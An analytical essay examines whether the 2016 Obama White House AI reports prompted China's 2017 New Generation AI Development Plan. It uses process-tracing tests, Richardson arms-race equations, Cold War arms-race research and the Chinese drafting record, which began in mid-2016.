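# Did American AI strategy prompt China's? Action and reaction in the US–China AI race

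## American and Chinese AI strategies, and the dispute over who reacted to whom

Since 2014, the United States and China have each published national and military strategies for artificial intelligence (AI). The documents set research priorities, economic targets and military plans, and many refer to foreign competition. Analysts disagree about how much each government was responding to the other's strategies when it wrote its own.

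Much of the argument concerns events in 2016 and 2017. In October 2016 the White House under President Barack Obama published two reports, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. On 20 July 2017 China's government released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. That week the Axios report *China declares AI war with US* (2017) noted that the White House had set out its own position only nine months earlier. In September two American analysts, Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, went further in a *Foreign Policy* article, *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017). They wrote that the Chinese plan was so similar to the White House reports that a reader might think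 its drafters had copies at hand.

The order of publication fits that reading, but it also fits others. Chinese planning for AI began before October 2016. In May 2015 Beijing issued Made in China 2025, an industrial policy. Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, later placed it beside the 2017 plan at the core of China's AI strategy. In May 2016 China issued a plan devoted to AI itself, the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. CSET's English text gives a domestic reason for the plan, which was meant to carry out a 2015 campaign to spread internet technology through the economy.

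In China Brief's *Technological Entanglement?*, from the end of 2017, Kania herself attributed AI's rise to the top of the Chinese agenda partly to concern about American plans and partly to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The United States appears to have moved first if the sequence starts in 2016, but an earlier start makes its strategy look like a response. In November 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched the effort that became the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy to regain military advantage through autonomy, AI and related technology. Hagel (2014) justified the effort in *A New Era for the Defense Department* by pointing to Russian and Chinese military modernization.

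### The institutions

In the United States, the White House and the Pentagon publish separate AI strategies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president, and its director manages the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. A subcommittee of that council, then five months old, produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, runs the armed forces and has its own research and procurement programmes.

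China's State Council, the country's highest administrative body, issued the 2017 plan. *China's New AI Plan*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the council as the supreme coordinator of 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments, one step below the Communist Party's Politburo. The Ministry of Science and Technology got much of the work and houses the office that oversees the plan's implementation. One of its vice ministers, Wang Zhigang, presented the plan to the public, according to *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

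The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national academy of senior engineers, advises the government on technology. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, so a State Council plan alone does not bind it. Military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military organisations, links the two systems. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has headed a party commission for that policy since early 2017, and Kania took the commission's role in the 2017 plan as confirmation that the PLA was involved.

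### What a strategy document does

A White House report has little force of its own. The 2016 report made recommendations to federal agencies and others, but it brought no money, which only Congress can appropriate, and the administration behind it left office three months later. An executive order is stronger because it directs federal agencies. President Donald Trump used one in January 2025 to commission America's AI Action Plan, but the plan was again a list of recommendations, and ChinaTalk expected long negotiation over them with agencies and other levels of government. Even the Pentagon depends on Congress for its budget, and Hagel closed his 2014 announcement by asking legislators for long-term funding and an end to automatic spending cuts.

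A State Council plan works more like an instruction. In the covering notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council tells every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan carefully. The industry ministry responded with a three-year plan with measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents that filled in the State Council's outline. The government of Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, issued its own plan on 4 December 2017, less than five months after the national one. The opening sentence of that plan, *浙江省新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), says its purpose is to carry out the State Council's plan.

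Even so, a Chinese plan is not a law, and much of its wording leaves officials room to choose. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* notes that Chinese policy documents typically use "should", where rules for government agencies use "must". *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, a 2025 paper on a dataset of central directives, builds on a scheme that sorts directives into prohibiting, authorizing and ambiguous ones. Many directives in the 2017 plan are ambiguous, telling officials to "strengthen" or "promote" dozens of things and leaving the schedules to later annual plans. The China scholar Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a letter to Santa Claus. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), he suggested that some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He also warned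 against dismissing the plan, because the leadership had put political capital behind it and would spend money on it.

Some Chinese documents also lack the State Council's authority. Beijing released its Global AI Governance Action Plan through a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Two documents with similar titles and dates may therefore commit their governments to very different degrees. Officials in Beijing, used to State Council notices, may also have taken the White House reports for a firmer commitment than they were.

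### Terms

*Action–reaction* is a pattern in which each side's step at least partly causes the other's next one. It would be action–reaction if Washington restricted chip exports because of a Chinese military programme, and Beijing then funded domestic chip factories because of the restrictions. Two governments that both buy AI because it has become useful are not reacting to each other, even if they buy it in the same month.

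A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe, and the second state responds. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known treatment in 1978. It can happen even when neither side has hostile intentions. A government cannot be sure what a rival will do with a new capability, so it prepares for the worse possibility, and the rival then faces the same uncertainty about those preparations. A security dilemma can drive an action–reaction sequence, but so can ambition, prestige or domestic lobbying.

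An *arms race* is a narrower kind of competition, in which states build up their armed forces against each other at an abnormal rate to get or stay ahead. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, denied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that one exists in AI, although he thought military competition could still lead countries to field unsafe systems. His reasons, as summarised in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), are that AI is a general-purpose technology that can't be counted like missiles, and that military spending on it grows far too slowly for an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, most scholars seem to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, though the military part of it could still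 qualify.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernization, in which militaries acquire similar technology for their own reasons. The two look alike in a chronology, which is largely why the dispute has lasted.

*Intelligentization* (智能化) is the Chinese term for building AI into the economy. PLA writers also use it for a change in how armed forces fight, with AI built into all parts of warfare. The term follows an older one, informatization, which covered the spread of computers and networks. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) presents intelligentization as the next stage after digital technology and networks, for the economy and society at large. The word's appearance in a civilian plan therefore does not show that the passage concerns weapons.

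### Three different races

"The AI race" may refer to any of three contests. The first is over which country makes the discoveries and builds the most capable systems. The second is over how widely companies and public services adopt AI and what they earn from it. The third is over AI in the armed forces. A country can lead in research and still trail in *deployment speed*, which is how quickly its military puts available AI into regular use, not how quickly anyone invents AI or how fast a system acts in combat.

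China's 2017 plan sets goals for research, industry and the military. It calls for major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and AI that supports military command and decision-making. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), lists research spending, business adoption and deployed military systems among the possible measures of the AI race. These measures do not move together. The results are mixed, though on balance they favour the United States, and people can support almost any story by choosing their statistics.

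The two governments have also stressed different goals. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan, which aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. ChinaTalk found no reference in it to defence or the military. America's AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, opens with a race for global dominance. Official texts are weak evidence of what a government does in secret, and ChinaTalk assumes that the PLA has its own plans. But the contrast is relevant to the charge that Americans invented the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. His claim could be true of superintelligence without applying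 to military AI.

### Chronology, 2014–2026

| Date | Country | Document or event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2014 | US | Hagel announces the Defense Innovation Initiative, the start of the Third Offset |
| May 2015 | China | The State Council issues Made in China 2025 |
| March 2016 | – | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| May 2016 | China | Ministries issue the "Internet+" three-year AI plan |
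| August 2016 | China | The State Council publishes a five-year science and technology innovation plan |
| October 2016 | US | The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (cover letter of 12 October) and the research and development plan |
| December 2016 | US | The White House publishes a follow-up report on AI, automation and the economy |
| 26 April 2017 | US | The Pentagon creates Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video |
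| 20 July 2017 | China | The State Council releases the 2017 plan, completed on 8 July |
| December 2017 | China | The industry ministry issues a three-year AI plan |
| 18 December 2017 | US | The White House publishes the National Security Strategy |
| June 2018 | US | The Pentagon creates the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| February 2019 | US | Trump signs an executive order on AI; the Pentagon publishes a summary of its AI strategy |
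| July 2019 | China | The State Council publishes a defence white paper |
| March 2021 | US | The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence publishes its final report |
| October 2022 | US | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | China | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| October 2023 | US | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
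| 20 January 2025 | US | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 20 January 2025 | China | The company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 23 January 2025 | US | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which commissions an AI action plan |
| 23 July 2025 | US | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Beijing presents the Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| August 2025 | China | The State Council publishes the "AI+" plan |
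| January 2026 | US | Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, issues a military AI strategy |
| March 2026 | China | Beijing releases the 15th Five-Year Plan |

### The questions in dispute

An American document prompted a Chinese one if, without it, China would not have written the document, or would have written it later, with less authority or with different content. An American report could have prompted the 2017 plan in this sense even if China had already intended to publish something on AI.

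China also influenced American military policy, because American officials have worried that China might field AI faster than they could, even while American laboratories led in research. Hegseth has described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Writers at Lawfare, a national security publication, cite that phrase and object that military AI, unlike a race, has no finish line.

In July 2025 Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Critics of American policy make a similar claim about who started the race, but they mean it as an accusation. Against both claims, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, itself a critical account, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, the year China released its plan.

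## What would show that one strategy prompted another

The claim that an American strategy prompted a Chinese one can be about the plan's existence, its timing, its rank (whether a ministry or the State Council issued it) or its content. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true when the others are false. If a ministry began a plan in 2015 and added one chapter from an American report in 2016, for example, only the content claim would be true. An order to draft an AI plan, dated before the American document, would refute the existence claim by showing that Chinese officials already intended to write one. Evidence on timing would be a changed schedule, such as an instruction to finish by summer what a ministry had promised for the following year. Evidence on rank would be a record of who took charge of the draft, and when. The published texts provide some evidence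 on content, but successive drafts would be far better, because they would show whether a passage was added after the American document came out.

Careful writers usually make a weaker claim than that American strategy caused China to have a plan at all. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania wrote only that early American steps towards a national strategy appear to have heightened Beijing's fear of falling behind. Heightened fear could explain why China issued its plan earlier or gave it a higher rank, but it does not imply that China would otherwise have had no plan.

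### Five tests

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to reconstruct decisions from documents and interviews, and they grade evidence by how strongly it can support or weaken an explanation. A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive. For example, a shooting suspect must have been in the city at the time, though being there doesn't prove guilt. A smoking-gun test might be whether the suspect was found with a recently fired gun. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation without definitively ruling out the alternatives, and failing it weakens the explanation without eliminating it.

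The dates provide a hoop test. If Chinese officials began drafting before the American document appeared, that document cannot have caused their plan to exist, though it may still have changed the plan's timing, rank or text. If they began afterwards, all four claims survive, but none gains much support, because any later plan would pass the same test. The relevant date is when drafting began, which may be a year or more before publication. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes a 1967 speech by Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, who said that even "realistically potential actions" on one side trigger reactions on the other. A government may therefore respond to speeches or leaks before the document comes out, in which case the speeches or leaks would be the cause rather than the document.

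The next test is whether the drafters read the American text. If none of them saw it, in English, in translation or in summary, they cannot have borrowed from it. The claims about timing and rank could still be true, because a senior official who had seen only a headline could have told a ministry to hurry. Evidence that the drafters did read the text would prove little, because officials whose job is to follow foreign technology read many foreign documents, including ones they don't act on.

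*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the American research and development plan of 2016 with China's 2017 plan. Both call for new algorithms, ethical use of AI, training and testing resources, a better-trained workforce and technical standards, although the Chinese plan also lays out a whole industrial chain. The paper treats this overlap as support for imitation but concedes that direct imitation is difficult to establish. That seems right, since almost any government planning for AI in 2017 would have listed algorithms, skills and standards. A copied mistake, an odd sequence of topics or a phrase with no earlier history in Chinese would be much stronger evidence. It would come close to proving that content was borrowed, and would also show that someone had read the original, but it would leave open why China wanted a plan. Finding no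 borrowing would weaken the claim about content but not the other claims, since a government can answer a rival's plan with a very different one.

Drafters may also name the American document as their motive. A private note from the time in which a drafter did so would be the best possible evidence on timing or rank. A public statement is weaker evidence, because officials who want money have a reason to point at a rival. Interviews years later have other problems. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a study that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, completed in 1995 from interviews with former senior Soviet defence officials. BDM's analysts argued that interviews can explain why officials took a decision, which archives rarely do, but admitted that memory is selective and fades with time.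 Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by what the interviewees said about the role of the arms industry. If drafters never mentioned the American document, that would prove very little, because few governments like to credit a rival with their own policy.

The last question is whether China would have issued the plan without the American strategy. The existence claim depends on the answer, which nobody can observe. Indirect evidence includes earlier Chinese commitments to write a plan, Chinese plans for technologies on which Washington had published nothing, and the behaviour of other governments. Min and colleagues cite an OECD count of more than 60 countries with AI policies, and most of those countries were not competing with the United States for leadership. With so many governments publishing, China would probably have produced some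 AI strategy within a few years whatever Washington did, which is a reason to doubt the existence claim. But this likelihood does little to explain why the plan came in July 2017 or why the State Council issued it. If China would have issued the same text on the same date and at the same rank without the American strategy, all four claims fail.

### Rival explanations

Two governments can publish similar plans because both are reacting to the same event. The obvious candidate here is AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. The faster bureaucracy would publish first and look like the leader, even if the slower one would have written the same plan without seeing the other's. If this explanation is right, other countries should have moved at about the same time, and Chinese officials should have talked about the event as much as about the American reports.

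China's domestic planning cycle may also explain an AI plan, since Chinese ministries write many of their plans to a five-year calendar. Min and colleagues list a plan for intelligent manufacturing from 2012, under the twelfth five-year plan, and a robotics plan for 2016–2020. If an AI plan was simply next in line, it would have been written without the American documents. But the calendar does not fully explain the 2017 plan, which came out in the second year of a five-year period and set goals well beyond it.

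Ministries also want budgets, so an AI plan could grow as each ministry adds a project of its own. BDM's witnesses said that the Soviet arms industry similarly delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and even built systems that the military did not want. Design bureaus competed to produce different missiles for the same missions, and when some officials called for cuts, industry leaders objected that these would cause unemployment. The budget motive does not rule out prompting. A ministry that had wanted an AI plan for years might have used an American report to win the argument in Beijing. The report would then have changed the plan's timing or priority, although the ambition was domestic.

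Finally, China may have copied the United States without fearing it. Organisation theorists call it mimetic isomorphism when an organisation models itself on one it regards as successful. Min and colleagues extend the idea to countries that industrialised late and are trying to catch up. If they are right, the American documents prompted at least the content of the Chinese plan, but no security dilemma was involved. A government that copies a leader out of admiration would not necessarily have stopped if the leader had sounded less threatening. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute described a similar pattern in the arms race in 1965, writing that some new defence spending by one superpower provoked no reaction from the other, and some provoked imitation instead of a direct counter.

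Researchers can separate these explanations when they have enough cases. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking policies in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with their neighbours and imitated larger cities, and that state governments coerced them. With hundreds of cities, a researcher can check whether a policy spread to the first adopter's neighbours or to places that resembled it. The dispute over AI strategies concerns only two governments, which is too few for this kind of comparison.

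### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his model for two countries, A and B, in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of A's arms and y the level of B's, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The number k measures how strongly A adds arms in response to B's, and l measures B's response to A. Richardson called a and b fatigue. These terms have a minus sign because the more arms a country already has, the more their cost holds back further growth. He called g and h grievance, a constant push to arm that does not depend on the other side's weapons. It could represent hostility, ambition or a strong domestic lobby.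 Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not mean them as a law of nature.

Both levels stop changing when the right-hand sides equal zero. The two countries reach this resting point if fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning a times b is larger than k times l. If reaction outweighs fatigue and both countries have some grievance, their arms grow without limit.

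If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, then at rest x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1, and the only solution is x = 2 and y = 2. Now suppose that neither country reacts to the other, so k = l = 0, but that their grievances are larger, with g = h = 2. The equations become x = 2 and y = 2, so both countries end up with the same arms as before.

Watching the countries build up their arms would not necessarily help. An indifferent pair could again have k = l = 0, but with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1. If both pairs start with no arms, the indifferent pair has the same arms levels as the reacting pair at every moment. When the two countries are so alike, a strong reaction with strong fatigue produces the same buildup as no reaction with weak fatigue.

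The difference appears when something changes on one side only. Suppose a new government in A wants more arms for its own reasons, so g rises by 1. The table shows where the two countries then settle, and where they settle if an outside event instead raises both g and h by 1.

| | Before the change | Only g rises by 1 | g and h both rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction (k = l = 0.5, g = h = 1 at first) | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 3.33, y = 2.67 | x = 4, y = 4 |
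| No reaction (k = l = 0, g = h = 2 at first) | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 3, y = 2 | x = 3, y = 3 |

When only A's grievance changes, B moves from 2 to 2.67 if it reacts to A and stays at 2 if it does not. Nothing else in B's situation has changed, so its movement must be a response to A. A one-sided change can therefore establish reaction in a way that parallel growth cannot. The last column shows that after a shared shock both countries arm more even if they ignore each other, so the analyst has to be sure that the change was one-sided.

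Some governments have made it easy to show that a rival's strategy prompted their own, because they announced a rule for responding to rivals. Smith notes that before the First World War, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Under that rule, a foreign shipbuilding programme could oblige Britain to build more ships even if nothing had changed in Britain. No one has found a comparable American or Chinese rule for AI.

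### What tests on arms races found

Richardson tried his model on the two alliances that went to war in 1914, and took the exponential growth in their military spending from 1908 as support for it. As in the worked example, the pattern has other possible explanations. Smith points out that exponential growth can also come from inside each country, for instance through a military-industrial complex, or from both sides responding to a third country.

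Later researchers used statistics to look for a response. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) applied causality tests from time-series research to the spending records of twelve pairs of countries commonly proposed as arms races. Such a test checks, roughly, whether one country's past spending helps to predict the other's present spending once the other's own past spending is taken into account. In most of the pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. In the rest, the data still did not fit the traditional form of Richardson's equations.

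Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, found that American defence budgets did respond to what officials believed the Soviet Union was spending. Policymakers routinely cited Soviet spending to justify higher budgets, but a growing body of research doubted that the United States reacted to it in any significant way. In Ostrom and Marra's model of the budget process, which included American public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending, the reaction to *estimated* Soviet spending was large enough to account for a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978. For AI strategies, the equivalent would be to study what Chinese officials thought an American document meant, which may differ a good deal from what it committed anyone to do.

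A government can badly overestimate or underestimate its rival. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) tested the common Cold War theory that American planners invariably overestimated Soviet forces and built too many weapons in reply, which forced Moscow to build more. He checked it against 51 predictions that defense secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (Wohlstetter, 1974) reported that eventual Soviet deployment exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases, and the top of it in 42. American budgets for strategic forces had meanwhile been falling since about 1961. This is strong evidence against a race driven by exaggerated fear in those years, but it does not rule out reaction, since a government can respond to a threat that it underestimates.

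Wohlstetter also objected to defining "reaction" too broadly, and his objection applies to AI. McNamara had decided against a thick missile defence of American cities because Soviet forces were large and growing, and the effort looked futile. If analysts count such restraint as a reaction too, Wohlstetter wrote, the action–reaction idea becomes a "portentous tautology", because no event could contradict it. Anyone who claims that Beijing responded to Washington should therefore say beforehand what would count as a response and how soon it would have to come.

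Interviews and archives supported each camp only in part. BDM concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in the quality of weapons, but that the number of Soviet weapons owed more to the needs of the arms industry. Nearly all the former Soviet officials BDM interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. American analysts at the time were unlikely to notice such reactions. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, they almost never considered that Soviet intentions and programmes might be partly a response to American actions.

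The argument continued after the Cold War, with the same evidence. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, defend American nuclear modernisation and deny that the United States led an action–reaction race. They cite Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Jimmy Carter, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". This is an informal version of the one-sided test, because if the Soviet programme was mainly a reply, an American cut should have slowed it. The evidence is rather weak, since a real reaction might take years to appear and Moscow may have been trying to catch up. Even Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two sides influenced each other. They quote an official Pentagon history from 1981, which rejected sweeping generalisations about action–reaction cycles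 and found "complex patterns of mutual influence".

Smith concludes from the statistical research that there is limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were among the better cases, with a fairly steady pattern of reaction between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Results also depend heavily on choices such as the exchange rate or the measure of arms, so a researcher with firm beliefs can keep adjusting these until the results fit those beliefs.

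### Why strategies are harder to test than spending

Despite these problems, military spending can be compared as a yearly figure, often over decades, while national AI strategies offer no such series. Between 2014 and early 2026 the two governments published perhaps two dozen documents important enough to compare, which is too few for the kind of test that Majeski and Jones ran. The documents also lack a common unit, so nobody can say whether America's AI Action Plan exceeds China's "AI+" plan, or by how much.

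An analyst could look for imitation by counting the terms that two strategies share. Min and colleagues did this for research papers, dividing the number of keywords that Chinese and American AI papers shared by the total number of keywords in both. They found that the time lag between the two countries' research topics had disappeared by 2018, and they treated growing similarity as a sign of imitation. But strategies might converge on the same terms because both governments were following the same advances in machine learning, and a count of shared terms would not reveal a drafter's reasons.

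Publishing a strategy also commits a government to less than buying weapons does. A budget at least shows what a government was willing to give up, whereas a strategy may be written to impress a foreign government or satisfy a ministry. McNamara's 1967 speech shows that a public text can mislead. He condemned the "mad momentum" of nuclear weapons but also endorsed a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China. Arms Control Wonk compares the speech with a private conversation in December 1962, in which he advised President John F. Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that. A historian who had only the speech would have a poor idea of why the United States had built so many nuclear weapons.

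Publication dates can also mislead. A government may settle on a strategy months before publishing it, and may be responding to a rival's secret programme rather than to anything in print. Cases where one side changes its policy and little else changes are rare, because strategies tend to come out amid elections, new products and other countries' announcements. The American export controls of October 2022 come closer to such a case than any White House report, because Washington acted on a known date and analysts can compare Chinese chip policy before and after it.

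## The White House reports of 2016 and China's plan of 2017

### What the White House proposed

The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016. The one on policy, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contained 23 recommendations from the National Science and Technology Council, most of them modest. The council wanted agencies to release more data for training AI systems, the Department of Transportation to keep developing rules for self-driving cars and drones, and universities to teach ethics to computer scientists. It favoured a "steady increase" in public and private research, especially basic research that companies were unlikely to pay for. It expected machines with the full range of human abilities to be at least decades away, and thought that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

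Few of the council's recommendations concerned foreign competition, and none called for the United States to beat China or any other country. The council recommended that the government monitor the state of AI in other countries for early warning of changes that might require a new American policy. Two other recommendations dealt with international engagement, including one to exchange more information with foreign governments.

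The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) covered only federally funded research. Its seven strategies concerned long-term research, collaboration between people and AI systems, ethical and legal effects, safety and security, shared data for training and testing, standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce. The government had invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and the council wanted federal money to go where industry was unlikely to invest. It left agencies to set their own research agendas. American readers might have worried about the plan's finding that the United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress.

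In December, the Executive Office of the President published a third report, on automation and jobs, in which it argued for aggressive policies to help Americans whom automation would leave worse off.

### What China proposed

China's 2017 plan was much broader, covering industry, public services, law and defence as well as research. It also had a timetable. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 the industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan, and China was to have its first AI laws and a system for assessing AI's safety. The target for 2030 was a trillion yuan, almost seven times the target for 2020.

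China's 2017 plan, in DigiChina's translation, ranked the country second in the world for AI papers and patents, but admitted that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The drafters expected AI to help with an ageing population, medical care, the courts and running cities. They also wanted it for "social governance", which included detecting changes in the public's thinking and mood early enough for officials to keep society stable, a use unlike anything in the 23 American recommendations.

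### The case that the reports prompted the plan

In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania listed four policies that the Chinese plan shared with the Obama reports: more long-term investment in research, cooperation between technology companies and the government, a supply of skilled people, and spending to limit AI's risks and social disruption. They wrote that many specific details were also similar, but the only one they discussed at any length was help for workers who lose their jobs to automation.

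Allen and Kania were mainly criticizing Washington. The Trump administration had proposed cutting AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10%, to $175 million, and more than 70 of the 100 posts in the White House science office were empty. They argued that China was carrying out a good policy that the United States had written and then dropped. This criticism was stronger if the two plans were nearly identical, which is a reason to check the similarity separately. Their first point of similarity looks weaker on inspection, because they described a call to "greatly increase" research investment, whereas the council had written of a steady increase.

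The 2017 plan itself contains a second piece of evidence. Early on, it states that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for national competitiveness and security and were hurrying to issue "plans and policies" (规划和政策), and it concludes that China must raise AI to the level of national strategy. The White House reports are an obvious candidate for what the drafters had in mind. The passage shows that they knew of foreign plans and used them to justify a national one. But it refers to developed countries in the plural and names none, and officials seeking the State Council's backing would have had reason to include such a passage whatever had prompted the plan.

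Kania returned to the question several times, and her answer changed. Her contribution to Creemers and colleagues' August 2017 brief on the plan was about China's wish to innovate independently and did not mention the White House reports. The *Foreign Policy* article followed a month later. In December, she named both AlphaGo and the American plans as causes in *China Brief*. Her strongest statement came in February 2018, when she told the *New York Times* that the American plans and policies of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's national strategy. Metz (2018) quoted her in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, where he also observed that the two countries' documents were remarkably similar.

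Her later essay for the Hoover Institution is more cautious. There she wrote that China's decision to give AI strong state support was "catalyzed to some extent" by Chinese concern about the apparent superiority of Western AI, as demonstrated by AlphaGo. This is a different cause from the one she had given the newspaper, not a softer version of the same claim. She mentioned American strategy only in the next sentence, where she made a weaker claim about Beijing's fear of falling behind. Kania also dated the American steps to "around that time", meaning the spring of 2016, rather than to the autumn, when the White House reports came out. The change matters because the drafting record is hard to reconcile with the autumn date.

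### When Chinese drafting began

On 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told reporters how it had come about (transcript, State Council Information Office, 2017). He said that in July 2016 Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and other academicians proposed that China launch a major scientific programme in AI. Li said the central leadership quickly accepted the idea and decided on both a national plan and a major research project. The science ministry, the state planning commission and the Academy then worked on the text with other bodies, under the direct leadership of Vice Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part, some of them from companies.

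Li was speaking a year after the event, and a Chinese official has an obvious reason to credit Chinese scientists instead of a foreign government. But *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a short Fudan University notice about a professor's appointment, supports his account. The notice is dated 1 September 2016. That day the professor had attended the founding meeting of an expert committee at the Academy of Engineering for a project called "AI 2.0". According to the notice, the science ministry had already commissioned the Academy to write a medium- and long-term strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, and someone at the top of government had approved the idea ("the governor of China", in the notice's rough English). The White House did not publish its reports until six weeks later, so the notice could not have been written to settle whether China had copied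 them.

The notice also shows that the 2030 goal, which many Americans read as a challenge, predated the American reports. The date has a domestic explanation. In August 2016 the State Council's five-year plan for science and technology launched fifteen "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" programmes, including one for big data and one for intelligent manufacturing and robotics. Planners adding AI to the country's large research programmes would naturally have given it the same target date.

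Chinese ministries had issued an AI plan, called "Internet+", in late May 2016, before the White House reports came out. It was an industrial programme, with projects for smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, security cameras, wearable devices and robots. In CSET's translation, its goals for 2018 were to bring China's AI technology and industry level with the rest of the world and to create a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. The 2017 drafters counted this plan among the foundations of their own.

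These dates rule out the October reports as the reason China started to write a national AI plan, but earlier American steps are harder to exclude. The White House announced its AI work on 3 May 2016, with a new subcommittee and four workshops between May and July. On 15 June the subcommittee ordered the research plan, and later that month the White House science office asked the public how the country should prepare for AI. Xu and his colleagues made their proposal in July, about two months after the first announcement, and American activity may have encouraged them.

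This is unlikely, though. By July the White House had announced only some meetings and a request for comments, so there was no American strategy to copy. The "Internet+" plan came only about three weeks after the May announcement, and ministries need longer than that to agree on nine sets of projects, so it can hardly have been a reply. Chinese engineers had been working towards a larger AI programme largely independently of Washington. If the May announcement had any effect, it probably gave people who already wanted such a programme one more argument for it.

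The White House reports could more easily have influenced China's plan later in its drafting. China completed the plan on 8 July 2017, almost nine months after the reports came out, so the several hundred experts involved had ample time to read both reports and change the draft.

### Whether the drafters borrowed

No public record shows which of the plan's drafters read the White House reports, but some probably did. The reports were free to download and came from the government of the leading country in the field, and the drafters included university researchers who publish in English. The drafters also knew in general terms what other countries were issuing. However, this is weak evidence that the reports prompted China's plan.

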